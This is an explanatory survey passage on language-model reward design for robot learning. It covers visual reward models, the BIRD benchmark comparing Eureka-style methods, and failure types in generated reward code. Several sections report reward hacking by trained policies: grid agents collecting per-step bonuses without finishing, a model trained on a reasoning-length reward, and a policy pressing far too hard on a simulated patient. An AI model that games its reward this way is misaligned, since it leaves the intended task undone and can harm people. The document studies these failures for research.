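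A vision-language model can also replace the reward code by scoring the robot's behaviour during training, for example by estimating how much of the task is complete. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build such a *learned visual reward model*. The simplest uses an existing model to measure how well an image matches the instruction. Others train on successful demonstrations, treating later frames as closer to the goal, or learn from comparisons between attempts. More recent ones fine-tune a vision-language model on examples of partial progress and failure.

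The main advantage of visual models is that they need only camera images, while reward code needs positions, speeds and contacts. They can also respond to qualities that nobody has defined as a variable, and one model can serve many tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that reward code may calculate exactly what its author wrote and still miss the intended behaviour because the available variables don't fully describe it.

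In exchange, the designer loses a reward that is fast and easy to correct. Anyone who reads the package code can see that it multiplies pushing by hand contact and can change that line, which isn't possible with a neural network. Each RDA candidate on ManiSkill also trained for 50 million steps. If a visual model took a hundredth of a second per step and judged one step at a time, the judging alone would take almost six days. Zhang and colleagues add that current models miss small movements and have weak memory. For example, when a robot has to pick up several objects, the first and second pick can look the same.

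In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 visual reward methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. Three of them gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three-quarters of cases, whereas a random choice would pick it less than half the time.

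Step-by-step judgements were much less reliable, especially when the robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two frames at a time, caught 36% of the setbacks, and only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real. Shown the whole video, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 24%. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the shelf. Only five of nine evaluators lowered their scores in response, and two ended up giving higher scores than before. None of the 27 had a way to report that the camera view didn't show what mattered.

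These results support the division of labour in Gran Turismo and RDA, where a visual model compares finished attempts and code supplies the reward at every step. A policy trained directly on a visual score has millions of chances to exploit the score's errors. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, *CriticHack*, in which such training raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. In an RDA search, the visual model chooses among 40 candidates, so its errors have far fewer chances to do harm, though it can still pick a policy that only looks right on camera. The survey by Liang and colleagues also covers CoRe, which combines both kinds of reward during training by starting with reward code and adding a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences.

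## BIRD: a matched comparison of reward-design methods

Almost every successor to Eureka was presented with an experiment in which it outperformed Eureka. These experiments use different language models, simulators, training budgets and feedback, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. BIRD, a benchmark released in October 2026 by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares several of the methods under the same conditions. The accompanying paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, reports that REvolve did best among the published methods, that the others were hard to tell apart, and that most refinements to the search made no clear difference.

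### Why published results conflict

In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran three earlier methods on six Isaac Gym tasks. On the human-normalised scale, RF-Agent averaged 2.15, REvolve 1.85 and Eureka 1.46. BIRD instead ranks REvolve above RF-Agent.

Several differences could explain the reversal. Chang and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-Max, whereas BIRD uses Claude Opus 5 and different simulators. BIRD also gives RF-Agent five rounds of search instead of the 11 in RF-Agent's published settings.

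The R²E ranking is also less certain than the averages suggest. The paper reports an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but its individual task results imply 1.97. About 70% of the remaining gap between the two methods comes from the cabinet task, where a weak human reward inflates every method's normalised score.

Eureka's results also vary between papers. In the original paper, its rewards matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks. In the rerun by Chang and colleagues, its reward for the Shadow Hand scored 4.93, while the human-written reward scored 6.94.

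### What the newer methods add to Eureka

Eureka builds each round only on the latest winning reward, whereas *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree. It chooses which branch to extend using Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which balances trying branches that have scored well against trying those it has explored little. The language model then changes a reward's structure or weights, combines it with other good rewards, or tries something different.

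R²E keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes new kinds of terms, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the current best reward, and the Evolver combines good rewards. R²E favours the Explorer in early rounds and shifts towards the other two in later ones.

R\* creates a quarter of each batch by copying a component from one stored reward into another, without calling the language model. It also refits the numbers in each reward to agree with comparisons between recorded movements. Programs written by the language model make these comparisons.

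ROSKA and LaRes reduce the amount of training instead. ROSKA starts each new policy from a blend of the best previous policy and a random network. LaRes trains a separate agent on each reward function, but all the agents learn from one shared store of experience, and LaRes recalculates the rewards for each agent.

Another way to save training is to avoid testing the same idea twice. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* argues that Eureka's batches often contain such repeats. In its ant example, the two functions that differed only in wording both scored 2.012, so the second training run added nothing. The paper's system compares the text and meaning of the candidates and trains only one from each group of near-duplicates. It also uses a separate optimiser to tune the numbers. Together, these changes cut the number of training runs needed to reach the best reward to 52% of Eureka's.

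### How BIRD makes the methods comparable

All these methods repeat a loop of writing reward functions, training policies on them, judging the policies and revising the rewards. BIRD describes each method in a short configuration file that lists the settings for every stage, such as how many candidates to write and how to select the best one. Methods with the same setting for a stage run the same code there. Eureka and RDA, for example, get their scores from different sources but use the same code to rank candidates. Sharing code removes accidental differences, such as in how implementations break ties.

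BIRD has configurations for 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them:

| Method | Published search (candidates × rounds) | Search in BIRD | What selects the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 | Score |
| RF-Agent | 8 × 11 | 8 × 5 | Score |
| REvolve | 16 × 7 | 8 × 5 | Score |
| R\* | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 | Score |
| RDA | 4 or 8 × 5 | 8 × 5 | Visual judge |
| CARD | 1 × 3 | 1 × 5 | Nothing, keeps revising |

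Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learning algorithm and settings on a given benchmark. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. CARD trained four, using about a tenth of the training steps, so its comparison with the others is not matched.

The 21 tasks come from four suites: ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World, five classic control tasks from MuJoCo, four tasks from Assistax in which a robot helps a patient, and walking and crawling from HumanoidBench. The researchers repeated each search ten times on the first two suites and five times on the others. The full study used about 1,500 searches and 2.2 billion tokens.

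BIRD changes some of the methods to compare them under equal conditions. REvolve normally uses people's preferences, but BIRD runs an automatic version that selects by score. This version also has three groups of rewards instead of 13, because eight candidates per round would leave most of the 13 groups with a single member.

The score that selects the winner is also unusual. On Meta-World it is the success rate, but on the other three suites it is the policy's total reward under the benchmark's hand-written reference reward. The language model is never given this reward's code, but four of the methods used an expert's dense reward to choose their winners on 11 of the 21 tasks, so the comparison doesn't test how well they would work on a new task without such a reward. It also leaves out policies trained directly on the reference rewards, so it compares the methods with each other but not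 with human designers.

### REvolve leads, and the rest are close

REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error.

The comparison doesn't show why REvolve leads. Eureka and REvolve differ in how they store old rewards, what they tell the language model about the environment, and whether they keep several groups of candidates. In a separate experiment, the researchers added two groups to other methods and found no clear benefit, so the groups alone are unlikely to explain the lead.

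RDA was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench than elsewhere. The researchers suggest that its visual judge lacked information. A camera can show whether a robot has pressed a button, but not how hard it is pressing on a patient's arm.

CARD had a tenth of the other methods' training budget and did worse than they did, but by less than that difference might suggest. It might be a reasonable choice for someone with little computing power.

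### More rounds bring less and less

Scores rose less with each additional round. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* reports a similar pattern for Eureka, whose performance fell during the search on 23% of the Isaac Gym tasks. In three-quarters of these cases, the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward function.

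The BIRD researchers also measured whether revision brings the generated rewards closer to the experts' ones. They used the *EPIC distance*, which removes differences due to potential-based shaping and then calculates the correlation ρ between two rewards:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical rewards have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 0.71. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference did not produce noticeably better policies.

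Differences in method may explain why the correlation with human rewards is high here but was mostly weak in the Eureka paper. That paper did not remove shaping, and it compared the rewards on everything a policy did while learning, whereas BIRD compares them only on the movements of a policy that can already do the task. Claude may also have seen Meta-World's rewards in training, since the code is public.

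If revision adds little, a designer could write all the candidates at once. Eureka tested this with 32 candidates and found that two rounds of 16 did better than a single round of 32. BIRD made the same comparison for a full search of 80 candidates on the ten Meta-World tasks. A single round of 80, with no feedback, had a success rate one percentage point higher than five rounds of 16, which is within the margin of error. A plausible reason for the different result is that Claude Opus 5 writes better first drafts than GPT-4 did.

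Feedback did help on hard tasks when there were fewer candidates. With 16 candidates in total, generating them all in a single round gave the worst results for opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. On the other seven tasks, how the candidates were divided into rounds made little difference.

### Thirty design choices, four clear improvements

To find out which parts of a method matter, the researchers tested 30 design choices one at a time. They switched each choice on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, and measured the change on nine tasks with five searches each. Some choices came from published methods and some were their own ideas. Four clearly helped:

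- **Keeping the best checkpoint.** Training pauses at up to 20 points to test the policy. A policy can get worse late in a run, so its final version is not always its best. This option keeps the version that earned the most under its own generated reward, which requires no outside score.
- **Summarising the feedback.** The language model gets its feedback on the trained policies in summarised form.
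- **Ranking by task success.** The search picks the reward whose policy completes the task most often. This is hardly surprising, because the final comparison also measures success, and it requires a success test that RDA tries to do without.
- **Showing four turns of history.** The language model sees the last four turns of the exchange about earlier rewards. Eureka shows it only the latest round, which takes two turns.

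Including the whole dialogue did not clearly help, so a little more memory seems to be enough for the gain. Several choices considered important in earlier papers also had no clear benefit, such as separate feedback on each reward component, a breakdown of the task into subtasks, and advice on reward engineering.

The component feedback is the core of Eureka's reward reflection, which clearly helped in the original tests with GPT-4 and more complicated robots. A newer model may need less help working out what went wrong, but this is a guess because BIRD did not vary the language model.

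A choice without a clear benefit may still have a small one, or a large one on some tasks, because nine tasks leave wide margins of error. One of the four successes could also be luck, since they come from 30 tests. If none of the choices had any effect, fewer than one on average would still look clearly helpful at the usual 95% level.

### ERA-U and ERA-S

The researchers next combined simple choices into a new method. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks where the existing methods still often failed. The result, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA:

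- The language model describes the idea behind a reward before it writes the code.
- Training keeps the best checkpoint, as described above.
- The judge gives scores on a continuous scale instead of choosing between 0, 0.5 and 1.
- The judge sees data about the robot's state as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

The U stands for unsupervised, meaning the search has no access to the benchmark score. ERA-S, the supervised version, differs only in that it ranks rewards by the same score Eureka and REvolve use, instead of by the judge's rating.

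In some intermediate configurations, the researchers checked each reward before training, somewhat as CARD does. The reward had to score a scripted expert higher than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, so the researchers dropped it.

ERA-U's success rate on the four development tasks was 0.21 higher than RDA's. A nearly identical configuration without the checkpoint rule beat RDA by only 0.01, but it also used about a third as much training, so comparing it with ERA-U doesn't show how much the rule contributes.

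To rank the methods overall, the researchers compared every search by one method with every search by another on the same task and counted which scored higher. They turned these wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. The top two kept their order when the researchers excluded the four development tasks, and also when they excluded three more tasks they had used along the way.

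The paper also says that ERA-U ranks above every supervised method except REvolve. This contradicts ERA-U's second place, unless REvolve is an exception only because ERA-U's lead over it is within the margin of error.

The ratings measure how often a method wins, not by how much. On the 20 tasks where the methods' scores differed, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and the two tied for highest on one. Older methods were best on the other seven.

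The methods had the same total training budget, but some policies had more training behind them than others. RDA and both ERA methods start each policy from the best one so far, so a fifth-round policy can build on four earlier rounds of training. The other methods start each policy from scratch. This difference can't fully explain the ERA results, because RDA has the same advantage and ranks lower.

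The researchers don't recommend ERA-U or ERA-S as finished methods and expect further search to improve on them. The ranking mainly shows that a short search over simple options was enough to beat more elaborate designs in this setting.

### High scores, strange behaviour

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each clip, and rated how fully the policy completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

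| Suite | Clips | Correlation (95% interval) | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters gave higher marks than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target, so the benchmark score is probably more reliable than the ratings. On HumanoidBench, the raters gave lower marks because the reference reward gives credit for upright forward motion that they did not regard as walking or crawling.

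Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and several flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The reference reward is therefore at least partly at fault, and Eureka, REvolve and ERA-S used it to choose their best candidates on these tasks.

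The most alarming example comes from the Assistax scratching task. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, a force that the researchers say would cause severe pain. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, set the target at 3 N, a thousand times less. In their reward, the term for scratching includes this factor, where f is the force:

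(f / 3 N) × exp(−f / 3 N)

The factor is 0.37 at 3 N, 0.27 at 6 N and less than 0.001 at 30 N, so pressing too hard earns the robot almost nothing for scratching. But the factor never becomes negative, so the reward doesn't penalize hurting the patient. A moment at 3,000 N scores no lower than a moment without contact, and the robot still earns the separate reward for keeping the tool near the target.

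The simulated force may be a poor estimate of the force on a real arm, because Assistax models bodies as rigid, and rigid contacts can produce much higher peaks than soft tissue would. Even so, an engineer would not want to put a policy with such a peak on a real robot.

Two raters are enough to establish that a policy can score highly and behave badly, because a single clear clip would show it. The hand-written policies and the force measurement also support this without relying on anyone's taste. Their ratings can't establish how often people in general would object, or which method produces the most natural behaviour. Both raters knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. On the clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, and the naturalness figure is based on 17 clips. The intervals in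 the table are also wide, with those for Assistax and Meta-World overlapping, and HumanoidBench contributes only two tasks.

The clips can also be used to check the visual judge, Claude Opus 5. Its ratings matched the human ratings well on poor policies. On high-scoring policies, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. This is a problem for RDA and ERA-U because their judge becomes less reliable when the search has to choose between a good policy and a better one.

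### Was the patient learning too?

BIRD treats reward design as a problem with one learner, but the Assistax tasks may have had two, the robot and the patient. The simulated patient controls the shoulder and elbow of its right arm in the scratching task and its head in the feeding task. Hinckeldey and colleagues train the robot and the patient together, with separate policies but one shared reward, so the patient can learn to lift its arm towards the scratching tool or move its mouth towards the spoon.

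The BIRD researchers used the trainer that comes with Assistax, at its tuned settings. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* doesn't say whether the patient also learned, but it probably did, since the patient normally learns with this trainer.

If so, every generated reward on Assistax trained two agents at once, and each score measures how well that pair worked together. A high score would not show that the robot can help a different patient. Hinckeldey and colleagues tested this by training robots with five simulated patients and then pairing them with 625 others. Performance dropped significantly, almost entirely because the robots adapted poorly to new preferences. The researchers had deliberately chosen five training patients who were unlike most of the others, and the drop was much smaller with a more varied training group. A second learner would also make the 3 kN force harder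 to explain, because the patient's arm could have been pushing against the tool.

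## How generated rewards fail on sparse tasks

Eureka discards most of its reward functions without recording why they failed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) sorts such failures into types and tests whether a language model writes better reward code when its prompt describes them. The model wrote much better code in the main experiment, but further experiments in the paper make it much less clear that the failure diagnosis caused the improvement.

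### Keys, doors and a sparse reward

The main tasks come from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green goal square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, it earns nothing for failure, and for success it earns

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

The limit on the 8×8 grid is 640 steps. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives an example where the direct route takes 18 steps and earns a reward of 0.97. KeyCorridor is harder to explore. The agent has to find a key hidden in another room before it can reach an object behind a locked door, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page.

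Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote the rewards for the main experiment. The reward code can read the agent's position, what the agent is carrying and a short text about the latest event. It can also store information within an episode to check whether it has already given a bonus. Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO for 3,000 episodes and measured success over the last 100. They used ten random seeds, each with its own generated reward function.

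### Reward flooding

*Reward flooding* means that small payments at every step drown out the reward for finishing the task. One of Haiku's first drafts for DoorKey, simplified here, contains an example:

```
if just_picked_up_key and not key_paid:
    reward += 0.2          # once
    key_paid = True
if just_opened_door and not door_paid:
    reward += 0.25         # once
    door_paid = True
if holding_key and not door_paid:
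    reward += 0.01         # every step
```

The last line stops adding reward when the door opens. An agent that picks up the key on step 6 and keeps the door shut until the step limit receives that reward 635 times, for a total of 6.35, while reaching the goal adds at most 1.

Discounting shrinks this advantage. The table gives the discounted totals from the moment the agent picks up the key, with γ = 0.99 as in the experiments. It assumes the agent could open the door on step 10 and reach the goal on step 18. The totals leave out a late penalty in Haiku's draft, which would change them by less than 0.01.

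| Payment per step for holding the key | Open the door and reach the goal | Keep the door shut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 2.20 |

At 0.02 per step, the agent earns more by never finishing. At 0.01, finishing earns slightly more, but the agent has to discover that. If it opens the door but doesn't find the goal, it collects only 0.48, so early in training it has good reason to leave the door closed. One-time bonuses avoid this conflict because the agent can earn more only by moving on to the next stage. Wang and colleagues note that these bonuses come close to potential-based shaping, though without its guarantee.

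Another generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and collected a high reward, but solved DoorKey in only about 5% of episodes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a well-known precedent from a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly and never finished the race.

Flooding also happens outside grid worlds. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward used to train a language model. The reward gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, whether or not the answer was right. The trained model got 9.4% of its answers right.

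### Misread interfaces and weak bonuses

Other reward functions were wrong about how the environment works. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some of the generated code treated the numbers as directions of travel. A line meant to reward walking left would then reward turning on the spot. The prompt made this mistake more likely by listing action 0 only as "left".

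Some functions also looked up information that the environment doesn't provide. This doesn't always cause a crash. In Python, `info.get("has_key", False)` returns False if there is no entry called `has_key`, so the function never gives a bonus that depends on it. Wang and colleagues ran each function on dummy inputs before training, but that wouldn't catch this error. When they later gave the language models a complete description of the interface, an automatic check found no invalid actions or unknown fields in any first draft or final version, so these errors seem to depend mainly on the prompt.

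In the remaining type of failure, *weak shaping*, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. This was rare and is hard to distinguish from a training run that failed for another reason. Misread interfaces were the most common problem on the grid tasks, and flooding was the most common on simulated robots. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, and a language model that labelled the same functions agreed with them in 71% of cases.

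### The repair loop

The repair loop starts with one reward function and a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, Haiku receives the reward function's code, the success rate and the average reward, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, a new policy trains from scratch for the full 3,000 episodes.

The revision prompt contains two kinds of advice. One is a fixed list of common mistakes, including an instruction not to add bonuses at every step. The other is a set of automatic warnings, which depend on the trial run:

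- **Reward hacking:** the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.
- **Weak shaping:** the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- **Plateau:** success has stopped improving after more than 1,000 episodes. This warning can never appear in a trial of 500.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Repair loop | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
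| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (fetch a box behind a locked door) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (cross a room with lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal in four rooms) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The generated rewards produced large gains on DoorKey and KeyCorridor but worsened results on LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent already succeeds fairly often without help. On three harder tasks, the success rate stayed below 8% with every method.

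In the run that began with the draft above, success in the trials rose from 29% to 67% and then 78%, and reached 99% after full training. The final code no longer rewards the agent for holding the key. It gives 0.3 for opening the door and penalises the agent for staying on one square for more than 60 steps. The printed code also stores how far the agent has got across the grid. Wang and colleagues say this tracking guides exploration, but it can't have, because the code never uses the stored value in the reward.

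No automatic warnings should have appeared in this run, because success was already above 20% in the first trial. Haiku had only its code, the two measurements and the fixed list to work with, and the list was enough to identify the faulty line.

### How much the diagnosis adds

The repair loop uses up to 4,500 training episodes, including those in the trials. Agents trained for 4,500 episodes on rewards from a single attempt reached 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor. Longer training therefore explains none of the gain on DoorKey, but it could explain about two-fifths of the gain on KeyCorridor.

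Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the advice:

| Advice in the revision prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list recovers about two-thirds of the difference on DoorKey and almost four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The additional gain from the warnings is too uncertain to distinguish from chance. On DoorKey, nearly all of that gain comes from one seed, which reached 1% success without the warnings and 100% with them. The warnings may even do harm. In a smaller test on KeyCorridor with three seeds, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the reward-hacking warning.

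The KeyCorridor result is also unstable. The paper contains five smaller reruns of the standard repair loop on this task, with three to five seeds each. Their averages range from 35% to 71%, all well below the headline figure of 86.7%.

In a stricter comparison, the first attempt received the same instructions as the repair loop. Both versions of each run started from the same reward function and seed, so only the revisions could make their results differ.

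| Language model | Task | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Haiku's first attempts were about 21 percentage points better on both tasks than in the main experiment, so the instructions caused much of the original gap. None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

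The tests could have missed a real effect of repair, because ten seeds give them little power. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, repair improved four runs and left the other six unchanged. Four differences of any size would all point the same way by chance one time in eight, and the correction multiplies that probability by six, to 0.75, so an improvement in only four runs could not have passed the test.

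A small search in the style of Eureka did at least as well as the repair loop. Haiku wrote two reward functions, the program kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice without being shown any warnings. Both methods used four model calls and 4,500 episodes. The search reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for repair, though these differences could again be due to chance. I would take the fixed list from this study and leave out the warnings, since a list is easy to add to a prompt and works with any kind of search.

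### Bad code or bad luck

A poor result can come from the reward code or from an unlucky training run. If f is the reward function and J is the final success rate, the total variance is

Var(J) = Var(E[J | f]) + E[Var(J | f)]

The first term measures how much the average result varies between reward functions. The second measures how much results vary among policies trained with the same function but different seeds. If three functions out of five always led to success and two always led to failure, all the variance would be in the first term.

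To estimate the split, Wang and colleagues trained with each of five reward functions on five seeds, for 25 runs per task. The tasks included Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Task | Reward code | Training seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
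| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a function works with some seeds and fails with others. One run per combination isn't enough to separate these cases from other random variation.

When a policy fails on DoorKey, the reward function should be changed, because training again with the same one would almost certainly fail again. This also explains why choosing the best of several candidates works so well there. When Haiku wrote three independent functions and only the one with the best trial run was kept, success rose from 58.3% to 92.3% without any revision.

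For Hopper, the estimates suggest that a new reward function would change much less. But five functions are a small sample. The 95% interval for the share due to reward code is 66% to 100% on DoorKey, 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor and 0% to 63% on Hopper, so only the DoorKey result is reasonably secure.

### Why the warnings misfire on locomotion

The warning for reward hacking relies on a test for success, which Hopper and HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) don't have. Their standard reward gives credit for forward speed at every step, and their success flag is always false. The program therefore recorded a success rate of zero with an average reward of about 2,000 and reported reward hacking after every trial. Haiku responded by removing reward terms that had been helping the robot.

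Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares the two halves of the trial run. It warns Haiku if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but performance hardly improved. HalfCheetah's return went from 2,040 to 2,215, about the same as the 2,190 from a single attempt, and Hopper's went from 525 to 472. Hopper reached 882 with its standard reward and 600 extra training episodes.

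## Why the Eureka loop assumes one learner

Every system described so far, with the possible exception of Assistax, trains a single policy on each reward function. The expression F(A(R)) represents only one policy and one score. In a team of robots, several policies learn at the same time, so the loop must handle problems that don't arise with a single robot, such as determining which robot caused a failure.

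### One policy and one score

Ma and colleagues formally define Eureka using a single *decision process*, which consists of states, actions and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. They also wrote the prompts for one learner. They ask GPT-4 for a reward that will "help the agent learn the task", and the function GPT-4 writes returns one total per step, with no place for a second agent's reward.

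Having one learner makes the score easy to interpret. All candidates for a task train with the same PPO settings in the same simulator, so if one scores higher than another, the cause is either the reward code or chance. The Eureka paper mentions credit assignment, but there it means using reward reflection to divide credit among the terms of the reward rather than among agents.

Ma and colleagues don't say why they left out teams, so any explanation is an inference from their experiments. The search needed a simulator as fast as Isaac Gym, and the claim of human-level design needed an expert-written reward to compare against on each task. The chosen benchmarks had both. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) describes Eureka and Text2Reward as aimed mainly at single-agent benchmarks, then adapts the loop to two cooks in the game Overcooked.

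### Two hands, one policy

Eureka's 20 two-handed tasks come closest to teamwork. Each Shadow Hand has 20 motorised joints, and in most of the tasks the policy can also move and turn the base of each hand, which adds six numbers per hand. The Eureka paper lists 40 or 52 action numbers per task, enough to control both hands, and uses one PPO implementation throughout. It doesn't state that one network controls both hands, but these details strongly suggest it. *R²E* says the same tasks require control of "two agents", but also lists the 52 numbers as a single action space.

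With a single policy, the network that throws an object also catches it. It receives data from both hands and learns from the overall result, so nobody has to decide whether the throw or the catch caused a failure.

The benchmark, Bi-DexHands, also has a multi-agent version, described in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Users can treat each hand, or even each finger and palm, as an agent. An agent receives data about its own hand, the object and the target, but not about the other hand. In the task of catching an object underarm, it receives 223 of the 422 numbers available to a single policy.

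All the agents get the same reward. For lifting a pot by its two handles, it is

r = 0.2 − d_left − d_right + 3 × (0.985 − d_target)

The first two distances run from each hand to its handle, and the third runs from the pot to its target. If the right hand drifts 10 cm from its handle, both agents lose 0.1 per step, and the left hand's agent has no data on the right hand. The reward for catching is even less informative, because it depends only on the object's position and orientation. Dropping the object lowers both agents' rewards equally, whether the throw or the catch was bad.

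Chen and colleagues compared a single PPO policy controlling both hands with MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO, using one agent per hand. The single policy did better on most tasks, which they suggest is because it could use all the observations. The gap was usually smaller on harder tasks that needed both hands, and they conclude that multi-agent learning improves cooperation. In their abstract, they go further and say that it helps with lifting a pot and stacking blocks. The smaller gap is weak evidence of better cooperation, because the gap can also shrink when a hard task lowers both scores.

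Splitting the hands also made training slower. On the underarm catch, the simulation ran at about 35,600 frames per second with PPO and 23,900 with HAPPO, so HAPPO would take about one and a half times as long to run the same number of frames. Eureka could therefore have turned these tasks into team problems without building anything new, but its searches would probably have been slower and its policies worse.

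Robots with separate bodies don't always have this choice, because they may lack a fast connection and each may have only its own sensors. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can choose among six actions, two agents have 36 joint actions and ten have about 60 million.

### A game with two learners

The standard model for several learners is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) defines it as having a set of states, plus a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. The next state depends on the actions of all the agents. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, called the *team reward*.

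For example, suppose robots A and B stand at opposite ends of a table, and each can lift or wait. The team gets a reward of 10 if both lift, and loses 1 for each robot that lifts. The total is therefore 8 if both lift, −1 if only one lifts, and 0 if both wait.

Whether A should lift depends on B. Suppose B lifts with probability p. If A lifts too, the team gains 10 with probability p and pays 1 in any case, so the expected gain is

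10p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 0.1. If B lifts in 5% of attempts, A does better to wait, and B does better to wait if A lifts that rarely. Rates that low are plausible at the start of training, since an untrained arm almost never lifts even a small cube.

Learning can end in either of the game's two *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither robot can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In one, both robots always lift and the team earns 8. In the other, both always wait and the team earns nothing.

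For A, the other robot is part of the environment. The chance that A's action a leads from state s to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_B(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over B's possible actions b. The physics, T, stays fixed, but B's policy π_B changes as B learns. This is *non-stationarity*. At p = 0.05, A should learn to wait, and at p = 0.5 it should learn to lift, although neither the table nor the reward function has changed. Devlin and Kudenko point out that the usual proof that a single learner will find the best policy no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed environment.

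### Dividing the credit

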